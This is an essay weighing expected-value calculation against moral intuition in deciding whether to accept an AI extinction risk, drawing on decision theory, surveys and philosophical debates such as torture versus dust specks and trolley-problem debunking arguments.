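# Expected-value calculation and moral intuition in weighing the risks and benefits of AI

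## The choice about AI and two ways of judging it

Advanced AI may cure diseases, slow ageing and make most people far richer, but it may also kill everyone. Governments, companies and voters have to decide whether to go ahead with it, and how fast, without knowing which outcome they will get. Some people estimate how probable each outcome is and how good or bad it would be, multiply the two, and add up the results. Others rely at least partly on moral intuition, a judgment of right or wrong that is not based on a calculation or a stated theory. The two methods give the same answer in most everyday decisions but can give opposite answers on AI.

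Suppose that eight billion people are alive and that each has 40 years left. The 40 comes from the philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, who takes a worldwide life expectancy at birth of about 73, subtracts a median age of a little over 30, and rounds. Suppose also that building a very powerful AI carries a 2% chance of killing everyone at once, and that if it does not, everyone lives g years longer than they otherwise would. Without the AI, each person can expect 40 more years. With it, each has a 98% chance of 40 + g years and a 2% chance of none. The gamble comes out ahead when

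0.98 × (40 + g) > 40, which means g > 0.82 years.

That is about ten months. Across eight billion people, a 2 percent risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, or 6.4 billion lost years of life, which ten extra months for each person in the good case would offset. On these figures, an AI whose only benefit was adding a year to the average life would be worth a 2 percent risk of human extinction.

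Many readers will accept every step of this calculation and still reject its conclusion. The dispute is about how much that reaction should count against the arithmetic.

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, half of whom would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. At a 1% risk, the expected-value calculation breaks even at about five months of extra life, so these people turned down roughly fifty times the gain needed to justify the risk. Their refusal is more striking because the question was about catastrophe, which need not mean extinction. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Häggström guesses that an average person, asked what risk of annihilation a thousand-year life would be worth, would dismiss the question as absurd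 and name no percentage. Since the other half of the Australians did not refuse, he may be right about only half of people.

Moral intuition and expected-value calculation sometimes agree. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing the four people in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse without calculating anything. Calculation gives the same answer, because for someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% risk of death reduces expected life by 146 days, far more than the five minutes saved. The two methods disagree only when the benefit is large enough to rival the expected loss.

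### What goes into the sum

The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, states that the right act is the one with the largest expected moral value, V(A₁)p₁ + … + V(Aₙ)pₙ, where A₁ to Aₙ are the act's possible outcomes, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities, and V is moral value. In the earlier sum, V was years of life.

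Zhao defends this rule, but he grants that it conflicts with common judgments even in small cases. Suppose 1,000 people have a deadly disease. One response has a 50% chance of saving all of them and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The other is certain to save 400. The first has the higher expected value, 500 lives saved rather than 400, but many people would still choose the second.

Expected utility is one way to explain their choice. It is the same sum, but calculated with a utility function, which can make each further unit of a good count for less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example from Bernoulli in which a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, but a pauper may not, because the ducats he could lose matter more to him than those he could gain. If utility in the disease case is the square root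 of the number of people saved, the safer response has the higher expected utility, with 20 for the certain 400 and about 15.8 for the gamble.

This helps less with AI than one might hope. If remaining life is valued by the square root of its years, with immediate death at zero, the break-even gain from AI rises from about ten months to about twenty, which many people would still find shockingly low. People may well be more averse to risk than this, which would raise the figure further. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even though the bet leaves their expected remaining years unchanged.

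Utilities also have to show how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely and must decide whether to take an umbrella. If carrying it scores 5 in any weather, getting wet scores 0 and walking dry without it scores 10, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. If the scores are instead 4, 2 and 8, leaving it at home is better, 4.4 to 4, although the outcomes are still ranked in the same order. Nearly everyone ranks human extinction last, but the calculation also requires a judgment of how much worse it is than the next worst outcome.

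The philosopher Torres notes that extinction is one type of existential catastrophe. The term also covers any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never again control what happens to them. Surveys often ask about the two together. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The expected-value calculation about AI covers only extinction, which is simpler to count.

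It also counts only people alive now. This follows the person-affecting view, which judges a choice only by its effects on people who exist or will exist regardless of that choice. The impersonal view also counts the lives of people who may never exist. On that view, extinction includes the loss of all the generations that would have followed, and a gain of ten months for each present person is far too small to outweigh it. Bostrom draws the same distinction and adopts the person-affecting view for his paper, leaving the impersonal analysis for later work.

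A person might accept all of these inputs and still object that nobody may run such a risk with other people's lives. That objection appeals to a side constraint, a moral rule that limits what people may do even when breaking it would produce more good. The usual example is a surgeon, who may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. A side constraint differs from giving rights violations a very large negative weight. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains, a theory could rank violations of rights as worse than any other loss and still permit some violations to prevent others. The surgeon's rule forbids killing the patient even to prevent other violations.

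Side constraints also differ from intuitions, because the intuition is the judgment that the gamble is wrong and a constraint is one explanation of why. Zhao expressly excludes cases where an option would violate a constraint, including any constraint against actively imposing a risk of harm on people. His defence of expected value therefore applies to the decision about AI only if no such constraint does, and many opponents of the gamble think one does.

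### Utilitarianism, expected value and the use of numbers

People who dislike the expected-value calculation about AI often call it utilitarian. The label conflates a theory of what is good, a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and a habit of putting numbers on things. These are easy to confuse because the calculation uses all three.

Utilitarianism is the theory of what is good. Total utilitarianism, the form that matters most here, holds that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the classic doctrine of Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick into eleven claims and notes that most pairs are logically independent. One of the claims is that the rightness of an act depends on its actual consequences, as opposed to the likely ones. Taken strictly, this means that a reckless gamble was the right act if it happened to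 turn out for the best, even though nobody could have known at the time that it would. So the classic doctrine does not by itself provide a way to choose before the outcome is known.

Expected value supplies a rule for weighing risks against benefits, and it works with any numerical measure of value. Expected utility is flexible in much the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, decision theorists today usually take utility to measure preferences, which need not be selfish, since a parent may prefer to die so that a child can live. A conservationist who cares about the survival of species but not about happiness can follow the rule as strictly as any utilitarian. She may not even need figures if it is clear which of two plans is likely to save more species.

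A utilitarian doesn't have to follow the rule either. A doctor who believes that only wellbeing matters can still choose to save 400 people for certain over a gamble on saving 1,000, because he thinks it reckless to risk saving nobody. He also doesn't have to calculate expected values before every choice. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker separates the standard that makes acts right or wrong from the procedure people use to decide, and such calculation belongs to the procedure.

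Finally, people who accept neither utilitarianism nor expected value can still use numbers. In Noetel's survey, 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where he puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight. People can set such a limit without adding up wellbeing or weighing the risk against a benefit.

Keeping these apart helps identify what someone is objecting to. Someone who thinks the 2% is a guess is objecting to the numbers and may still be a devoted utilitarian, while someone who prefers a certain good to a larger uncertain one is objecting to the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), names four main challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, incomparable goods, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. A utilitarian could consistently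 raise at least three of them.

### How large the probability is

The arguments also depend on how likely the catastrophe is. If p is the chance that AI kills everyone, and each person has 40 years left, the break-even gain is 40 × p / (1 − p) extra years per person if AI doesn't kill everyone.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Extra life each survivor needs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10³⁰ | about a billionth of a trillionth of a second |
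| 1 in a million | 21 minutes |
| 2% | 10 months |
| 10% | 4.4 years |
| 25% | 13 years |
| 50% | 40 years |

In practice, hardly anyone objects to a risk far below one in a million. Häggström would not worry about a chance of 1 in 10³⁰, since he thinks he runs a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street. A wrong turn in Sarajevo, for example, helped to start the First World War. He is less sure about one in a million. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, and he thinks a figure like that deserves very serious weight. But it comes from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. A similar calculation appears in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. When probabilities are this small, people disagree about whether such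 calculations should guide decisions at all.

That doubt hardly applies to a risk of a few percent. Patients weigh risks of that size before an operation, and nobody calls that Pascalian reasoning. Expected value also conflicts most clearly with intuition at this level of risk, because the gain needed to justify the risk is so small that almost any real benefit is enough. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reports surprise at how easily risks of this order could turn out to be "a rational gamble for humanity". People who still reject the gamble need a different kind of reason: that future generations count, that risking everything is worse than risking a part, or that nobody asked the people whose lives are at stake.

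Once the risk of extinction reaches tens of percent, the benefits needed to justify it become hard to achieve. To offset a 25% risk, AI would have to give every survivor 13 more years of life, which better drugs and faster economic growth are unlikely to deliver. The gamble is then worthwhile only if AI can do something much bigger, such as defeating ageing, or make life far better as well as longer. Someone who does the calculation and doubts that AI can do this will refuse the gamble, as will someone who goes by intuition, and their disagreement with the optimist is largely about facts. Häggström puts the current risk well above 10%.

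He also warns that it matters whether a percentage describes the risk from one product or from the whole enterprise. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one new AI model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one too, and for each competitor's. With independent risks of 2% each, the chance that humanity survives 35 releases is slightly below one half. A risk of a few percent per product can therefore become a risk of tens of percent overall.

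### Three positions

Some people think the right response to all this is to estimate the probabilities and values as well as possible and choose the option with the highest expected value. Bostrom's paper is the clearest example of this method applied to AI. He compares developing AI to having risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, but in a preface he tells readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says a final judgment would need to consider other factors too.

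Others hold that some risks are wrong to take whatever their expected value. On their book's website, under *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a global ban on advanced AI, call it "mustache-twirling villainy" to risk every life on the planet for a small chance at one's own immortality. In the same passage they also appeal to the odds, advising people willing to take that risk that they would have a better chance if they preserved their brains for later revival.

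Still others use arithmetic for part of the question and intuition for the rest. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Aaronson says he would accept a risk of perhaps 2% in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. He separately estimates a chance of about 2% that the race to build AI will play a central causal role in human extinction. But he gives what he calls an "emotional answer" for why he is not more afraid. He has spent his life siding with clever outsiders against the people who fear them, and he is reluctant to change sides just because the outsider is a machine.

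## The case for deciding by expected value

Someone who favours calculation would tell Aaronson that his sympathy for outsiders has no bearing on whether AI will kill anyone. That is a reason to distrust the feeling, but deciding by expected value needs separate support. The arguments for it draw on the theory of consistent choice, the results of long series of decisions, the interests of each person at risk, and the prices people unknowingly put on lives. Most of these arguments are stronger for ordinary decisions than for one that could kill everyone.

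### Consistent preferences

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, lists four such conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
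- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still prefers A when both options carry the same added chance of ending in some third outcome instead.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, a person will give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is large enough.

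The utilities come from the person's own choices. Suppose A is a world in which AI gives everyone a thousand more years of life, B is life as it is now, and C is extinction. If A has a utility of 1 and C has a utility of 0, the utility of B is the chance of A at which the person would be indifferent between keeping B and taking a gamble between A and C. Someone who would accept at most a 2% risk of extinction gives B a utility of 0.98, and someone who would accept at most a one-in-a-million risk gives it 0.999999.

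Both people satisfy all four axioms and maximise expected utility, yet they would disagree about almost any real proposal to build advanced AI. The theorem gives no reason to side with either. It also does not require anyone to be risk-neutral about saving lives, since a person who prefers saving 400 people for certain to a 50% chance of saving 1,000 can satisfy the axioms too. Zhao warns against confusing the theorem with the moral claim that people ought to maximise expected moral value. He quotes the philosopher James Dreier, who thought that even the advice to maximise expected utility was misleading, because anyone who obeys the axioms already does so.

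The theorem can expose conflicting preferences. In what philosophers call a money pump, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original option, three cents poorer.

Violating independence costs money in a similar way. In *On expected utility, part 2*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a coin flip that saves five people on heads and nobody on tails. After heads, the player may save the five or flip again for a chance to save 15. Suppose a player would pay a dollar before the first flip to rule out the second, but after heads would pay a dollar to restore it. Half the time, this player spends two dollars to return to the original gamble.

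Carlsmith uses such chains of coin flips to defend long shots. If a person is always indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and an even chance of saving twice as many, then seven flips in a row make a 0.8% chance of saving 128 people as good as saving one for certain. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 must then be better than saving one. (Carried on without limit, the same steps lead to fanaticism, the preference for tiny chances of enormous goods.)

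The people who most need persuading to decide about AI by expected value are those who would accept no risk of extinction for any benefit. They break continuity, the axiom with the weakest support. Bales points out that philosophers have devised money pumps against people who break the other three axioms, but none against people who break this one. At most, they have shown that such a person would pay a fixed price, say a penny, to avoid a 10% risk of the worst outcome, and the same price to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. This is odd, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the person gets a lower risk in return.

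A better reply is that nobody lives as if no benefit could justify any risk of catastrophe. If Häggström is right that even crossing a street could set off a global catastrophe, a person who lived that way could never cross one. Most people who say they would never gamble with extinction probably mean that the risk would have to be extremely small. That view is compatible with all four axioms, but it leaves open how small the risk must be.

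### The long run

Risk neutrality about lives therefore needs a separate argument. Zhao argues that even people who dislike risk should usually choose as if they did not. He thinks a game-show contestant who has won $50,000 for charity should give it up for a 10% chance of $1 million, provided each extra dollar does as much good as the last.

The traditional argument is that deciding by expected value tends to produce better results over many repeated choices. If health officials faced the earlier disease case 100 times, always choosing the safe response would save 40,000 people, while always gambling would save 50,000 on average. The variation due to chance grows in proportion to the square root of the number of choices, much more slowly than the total saved. Over 100 rounds, there is only a 2.8% chance that always gambling would save no more people than always choosing the safe response.

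Zhao finds two gaps in this argument. Few people ever face the same decision 100 times, and a risk-averse person may care a great deal about the remaining 2.8%. He addresses the first by replacing repetitions of one choice with a long series of different ones, such as all the risky moral decisions a person makes in a lifetime. For the second, he relies on a mathematical result about adding risks together. If the risks are independent and no decision's stakes far outweigh the rest, everyone except the extraordinarily risk-averse will prefer the whole series of higher-value gambles to the whole series of safer options. His example of an extraordinarily risk-averse person is someone who would rather lose $50 for certain than face a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of losing $100.

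Zhao offers two ways to extend this argument from a series of decisions to a single one. A person can choose the best plan for a lifetime and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice, or follow the rule that would have the best prospects if everybody followed it. An old man with only a few decisions left might object to both because his own series is too short for the risks to even out. Zhao concedes that a lifetime plan gives this man no reason to gamble, but thinks the rule still applies because the man has no grounds for making an exception of himself.

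Specialists disagree about how much long-run arguments of this kind show. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) criticizes the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which lets people give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. Thoma argues that people who think in terms of extended courses of action will end up choosing approximately as ordinary expected utility theory recommends, so Buchak's theory is hardly a real alternative. But Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, concludes that long-run arguments do not defeat theories that allow risk aversion. In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (2022), he gives a different argument for risk neutrality. He claims that evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what performing it would be evidence of, implies risk neutrality, at least for moral decisions and on plausible assumptions about the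 world. Anyone who rejects evidential decision theory can reject this argument.

Even if Zhao is right about ordinary decisions, his argument does not apply to extinction. Suppose each of eight billion people had a separate operation with a 2% risk of death. The number of deaths would almost certainly be within 50,000 of 160 million. With an AI that kills either everyone or nobody, all eight billion lives depend on a single outcome, so the risks do not average out.

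Extinction would also end the series. As with the 35 AI releases, humanity would probably not survive if it accepted a 2% risk every time the expected value favoured doing so. A gambler who keeps staking everything on favourable bets has the same problem. Kelly betting, a rule for sizing repeated bets, is meant to solve it.

Zhao admits that his argument fails where one decision matters far more than the rest, and claims only that it covers almost all people in almost all decisions. The argument is still useful for AI policy because officials make many smaller choices, such as which safety research to fund, where they can recover from a mistake and try again. For those choices, playing safe every time is likely to do worse than deciding by expected value.

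### Each person's prospects

Carlsmith gives an argument for expected value that doesn't depend on a series of choices. In the example, a thousand people are drowning. One rescue plan will certainly save one person, picked at random, and a second plan has a 1% chance of saving everyone. Each person has a 0.1% chance of living under the first plan and a 1% chance under the second, so all thousand would want the second, even though it will probably save nobody. Carlsmith asks in what sense a rescuer who chooses the first plan is helping people.

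Some philosophers think it matters whether the rescuer knows who the one survivor would be. Carlsmith answers that if it did matter, all thousand people would have reason to pay to keep the rescuer from finding out. He thinks this shows that the knowledge should make no difference.

Bostrom's comparison of AI with risky surgery has the same appeal, since everyone alive will eventually die anyway. If AI would raise each person's life expectancy despite the risk, refusing it seems to be against everyone's interests.

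But a gamble that raises average life expectancy can still leave some people worse off. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone and otherwise adds one year to each life. The gamble then raises life expectancy only for people with fewer than 49 years left, so older people would gain but children and many young adults would lose. If AI instead added ten years, everyone with fewer than 490 years left would gain, and the conflict would disappear. The argument can therefore support a gamble on very large benefits, but not the ten-month bargain described at the start of this report.

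It also assumes that people want a longer expected life, yet half of the Australians in Noetel's survey turned down a gamble that offered one. An argument based on what each person would choose can't easily claim that the gamble is good for those who refuse it. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen discusses the view that people choosing for others should adopt the others' attitudes to risk, or be cautious if they don't know them. He criticises using this view to settle decisions about future generations. The view seems more plausible for people alive now, and if it is correct, someone has to find out what they would accept before claiming that a gamble is in everyone's interest.

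Carlsmith's other argument for the long shot bears on extinction in particular. In it, one ball is drawn from an urn of 100 numbered balls. If ball 1 is drawn, 1,000 people live, and otherwise they all die. For any one of them, living if ball 2 is drawn instead would be just as good, since the two balls are equally likely. Moving people one at a time from ball 1 to the others eventually assigns ten people to every ball, so ten people live whichever ball is drawn. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is therefore as good as saving ten for certain.

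By the same reasoning, a 2% chance of killing all eight billion people is exactly as bad as killing 160 million for certain. Many people would disagree, because humanity would survive the 160 million deaths. The urn argument works only if the value of saving each person does not depend on what happens to the others. Carlsmith says this assumption is plausible for lives and makes them an easy case for expected value. It is much less plausible when everyone dies, especially to someone who also counts the generations that would have followed.

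### Prices nobody states

People who refuse to calculate still have to choose, and their choices implicitly put a price on lives. In *Feeling Moral*, Yudkowsky tells a story about researchers who calculated a project's cost per life saved and recommended it to a government agency as good value. The agency rejected their report because it said nobody can put a dollar value on human life, and then decided against the project. Yudkowsky names neither the researchers nor the agency, so the story illustrates the point but is not evidence for it.

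He also gives the example of a fundraiser who could spend $700,000 on a bone marrow transplant for one patient, or on mosquito nets that would prevent some 200 children from dying of malaria. Choosing the transplant means treating one patient as more important than 200 children, even if the fundraiser never made the comparison.

Unstated prices are also hard to keep consistent. Suppose one ministry spends $10 million for each life it saves, while another turns down projects that would save a life for $100,000. Moving $10 million from the first to the second would save 100 lives and lose one. This is an improvement whatever a life is worth in dollars, but finding it requires calculating the cost per life saved in each ministry.

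Carlsmith extends the point to probabilities. A gardener wants to go for a walk, but she has heard that deer may eat her garden while she is out. If the garden is worth ten walks to her, she should go only if the chance of deer is below 10%. If she goes, she is acting as if the chance were below 10%, and if she stays, as if it were higher, even if she thinks nobody could estimate it.

Governments are in the same position with AI. Suppose a government cares only about the expected lifespan of people now alive, and thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone. If it bans AI, it is acting as if the benefits were worth less than ten months of life per person.

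Critics can challenge that qualification. A single choice fits many combinations of probability and value. Carlsmith notes that a gardener who stays at home might think the deer have a 1% chance of coming and value her garden at 150 walks, or might think the chance is 10% and value it at 15. More seriously, a choice may not show how much someone values each outcome. The surgeon who refuses to kill one patient to save five others does not think the one is worth more than the five, since he would treat the five if he had to choose whom to treat. Carlsmith claims only that people who want their choices to be consistent with expected utility are always assigning probabilities and values. Someone who follows a side constraint may not want that consistency.

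Defenders of expected-value calculation can reply that even a rule against risking other people's lives needs a numerical limit. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, and hardly anyone thinks this makes driving wrong. So anyone who objects to imposing risks must decide how much risk is too much, and it is better to state that limit openly than to let it shift from case to case. I think this is right, but it only supports stating a limit, which someone can do without weighing the risk against benefits.

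### "Shut up and multiply"

Yudkowsky makes the case most bluntly. He asks readers to choose between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500. Most people, he writes, take the certain 400, although the gamble saves 450 on average. But when the same options are described as 100 certain deaths and a 10% chance of 500 deaths, most people take the gamble. He concludes that people should "shut up and multiply" when lives are at stake, and give no weight to how comfortable they feel with a plan.

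Zhao describes the same reversal in a 1981 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and he grants that it weakens such intuitions as evidence. But the reversal does not show which of the two answers is mistaken. A person who chose the certain option under both descriptions would be consistent without maximising expected value.

The slogan does not commit Yudkowsky to building advanced AI, because he thinks the odds are terrible.

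Yudkowsky's most notorious example is a thought experiment from 2007. Either one person suffers 50 years of torture, or each of an unimaginably large number of people gets a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. Yudkowsky chooses the torture, reasoning that enough tiny harms must add up to more than one enormous harm. Torres thinks most philosophers would vehemently object.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, defends Yudkowsky's answer by moving from torture to discomfort in small steps. Putting 100 people in water at 199.99 degrees is surely worse than boiling one person at 200 degrees, and putting 10,000 people in water at 199.98 degrees is worse again. After 9,000 steps, the water is an uncomfortable 110 degrees and the number of people is a 1 followed by 18,000 zeros. If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive,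 then the mild discomfort of all those people is worse than boiling one person.

One reader objected that small pains do not add up to agony, just as no quantity of radio waves can knock an electron loose the way a single gamma ray can. In *Revisiting torture vs dust specks*, a defender of choosing the specks insists on counting people one at a time, so that no one person's speck outweighs the torture. But somewhere in the series of small steps from torture to specks, both have to find a pain that is worse than an imperceptibly milder one, no matter how many people suffer the milder one. A participant in the same discussion admits to having no good way to draw that line.

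Yudkowsky overstates his case, though, when he says denying the sum is incoherent. Suppose the first speck has a badness of 1, the second ½, the third ¼, and so on. The total never exceeds 2, and a person with these values can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms while always preferring the specks to the torture. Bentham's Bulldog makes a better argument by asking why a speck in one person's eye should matter less because strangers in distant galaxies have specks in theirs. This is a strong moral argument, but it relies on an intuition about what matters that the theorem does not supply.

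A person can reject Yudkowsky's answer and still accept a gamble on AI. When everyone shares both the risk and the benefit, each person can weigh a chance of death against a longer life of their own, without adding one person's small gains to another's. That addition becomes unavoidable when the gains and losses fall on different people, as they would if a risk to everyone now alive made life slightly better for a vast number of future people.

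## The case for giving moral intuition authority

People who want to give moral intuition some authority in decisions about AI start by pointing out that everyone in ethics relies on it somewhere, including those who calculate expected value. Even the argument for preferring one person's torture to dust specks in the eyes of a vast number of people rests partly on a moral intuition. But experiments have shown that some intuitions are unreliable, so anyone who appeals to an intuition about AI has to explain why it deserves trust.

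### Testing theories against cases

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described a method he called reflective equilibrium, which many moral philosophers use in some form. A person begins with the judgments she is most confident of, provided she made them when she was calm, informed and had nothing to gain. She then looks for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she gives up whichever seems less credible after thinking about both, and she keeps adjusting until her judgments and principles fit together.

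Utilitarians also test theories against judgments about cases, as opponents of the AI gamble do. One version of utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average wellbeing instead of the total. Derek Parfit pointed out that, on this view, if everyone alive were in agony, creating more people in slightly milder agony would be an improvement. Hardly anyone accepts that, which is one reason few utilitarians defend the average view.

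The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer has criticised the method since the 1970s. He suspects that many common judgments are left over from religions people no longer believe in and from customs that suited societies of the distant past, so a theory built to fit those judgments would repeat their mistakes. He would rather start from a few principles that seem undeniable on reflection. His approach still relies on intuition, but about principles rather than cases.

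A confident judgment about a case can also be better supported than the argument against it. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in this way against sceptics about the external world, saying he was surer that he had two hands than of any premise in their arguments.

One extra year of life for everyone justifies a 2% risk of extinction if years of life are all that counts, if they add up across people, if expected value is the right rule for a choice that could end everything, and if no side constraint forbids the gamble. Because these four premises together entail that the bargain is right, someone who is 95% sure it is wrong must assign them probabilities of being false that add up to at least 95%. That is an average of at least 23.75% per premise, so she can't consistently be 90% sure of each of them. If she is, she has to revise something, but consistency alone doesn't determine whether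 it should be a premise or her view of the bargain.

Confidence in an intuition isn't enough to give it authority. A man in 1800 who was 95% sure that women should not vote could have defended his view in the same way. And since nobody has lived through human extinction, experience has never corrected people's intuitions about it as it corrects their judgments about lying or breaking promises.

### What a sum of lives leaves out

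One defence of the intuition about AI is that it responds to a loss the calculation omits. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell distinguished the deaths of billions of people in a nuclear war from human extinction, which would also prevent future generations from being born. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a full life but that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after they die. He thinks many people would then see little point in cancer research, or in much else they now care about, and that the value of present lives therefore depends partly on others coming later. Johann Frick (2017) argues that humanity's survival is valuable in itself, apart from the happiness of future people.

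Ordinary people give similar reasons. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans why extinction would be bad. The three reasons they endorsed most strongly are all missing from a count of lost years of life: the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died.

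Someone who accepts all this can still multiply, by adding the loss of humanity to the sum. Call that loss L, and measure it in years of life per living person. At a 2% risk, the gamble on AI then comes out ahead when

0.98 × (40 + g) − 0.02 × L > 40.

If losing humanity adds as much harm as the deaths of everyone alive, L is 40, and the break-even gain rises from ten months to about twenty. An L of 40 is far too small to explain why half of the Australians in Noetel's study refused a 1% risk in exchange for 20 more years of life and a solution to climate change. Even if the catastrophe in that question meant extinction, and solving climate change were worth nothing, L would have to exceed 1,940 years per person, which would make the loss of humanity more than 48 times as bad as everyone's death. People who care about all future generations may find that figure low, but most people don't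 seem to think about extinction that way at first.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested people's intuitions about extinction with a thought experiment adapted from Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. Parfit thought the step from near-extinction to extinction was greater, because only extinction destroys the whole future. Of the 213 British participants who answered, 23% agreed with him.

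Other participants read altered versions of the question. The table gives the share in each group who thought the final step to extinction was the greater one.

| Version of the question | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile but kills nobody | 47% | 29% |
| Plain, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
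| Survivors' descendants have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

All these differences from the plain version are statistically significant except the American result for sterility. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect what would have come later. When the question involves fewer deaths, or mentions the future, more people see extinction as uniquely bad.

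The wonderful future adds new information, so people who changed their answer because of it were not inconsistent. The reminder is more revealing, because it doubled the share who agreed with Parfit even though it was only that survivors could recover and go on to a long future, which participants could have worked out for themselves. It may also have hinted at the answer the researchers had in mind. But in both countries, people who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to agree with him, which suggests that the unprompted answer is less considered.

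The unprompted answer also limits how far the loss of humanity can explain a refusal to gamble. Killing 80% of eight billion people causes 6.4 billion deaths, and killing the rest causes 1.6 billion more and ends humanity. Someone who adds up deaths and still thinks the first 6.4 billion are worse must value humanity's survival at less than 4.8 billion lives, which makes L less than 24. At a 1% risk, valuing survival that highly raises the break-even gain from five months to at most eight. If Australians think as the British and Americans do, most of those who refused Noetel's offer must have had some other reason.

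### The debunking argument

A judgment that survives reflection could still be mistaken if its source has nothing to do with right and wrong. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, argues that many intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism have such a source. He relies on two cases about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people approve of turning it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but most disapprove of pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop it, although this would also kill one person to save five.

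In 2001, Greene and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 people as they considered 60 dilemmas. Cases like the footbridge produced more activity in areas associated with emotion than did cases like the side track. In a 2009 experiment, 31% of participants approved of pushing the man by hand, but 63% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a distant switch.

Singer offers an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people could kill each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so humans evolved a strong aversion to that kind of violence but no such aversion to flipping switches. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing was available a million years ago. Greene and Singer conclude that the intuition about the footbridge is not good evidence against utilitarianism.

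The philosopher Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), and some of his objections concern the data. Greene's team had reported that people took longer to approve of personal violence than to condemn it, as if they had to overcome an emotion. But the dilemmas included cases such as pushing a hated boss off a building, which nearly everyone condemns at once, and those quick answers lowered the average time for condemnation. When other researchers removed the dilemmas that hardly anyone approved of, the difference disappeared.

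Berker's main objection would hold even if the data were perfect. Brain scans can show that people respond to physical force, but not that physical force is morally irrelevant. Greene and Singer need that premise, and they reach it by thinking about cases, as their opponents do, so their argument sets one intuition against another.

This is correct, but the experiments are still useful because they can reveal influences on people's judgments that they may not have known about. Most people who learn that they condemn a push but approve of a trapdoor would conclude, by their own moral judgment, that the difference shouldn't matter so much.

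In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), the philosopher Guy Kahane points out that evolution also explains why people think pain is bad and pleasure is good. If an evolutionary origin discredits a moral belief, it discredits these beliefs too, and a utilitarian has nothing left to maximise. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) answered that at least one utilitarian principle survives, the belief that everyone's good matters equally. Natural selection favours care for oneself, one's family and one's group, so it can't easily explain this belief. Kahane replied that impartiality doesn't specify what is good. A person who believed only that everyone counts equally would have no reason to prevent pain rather than cause it.

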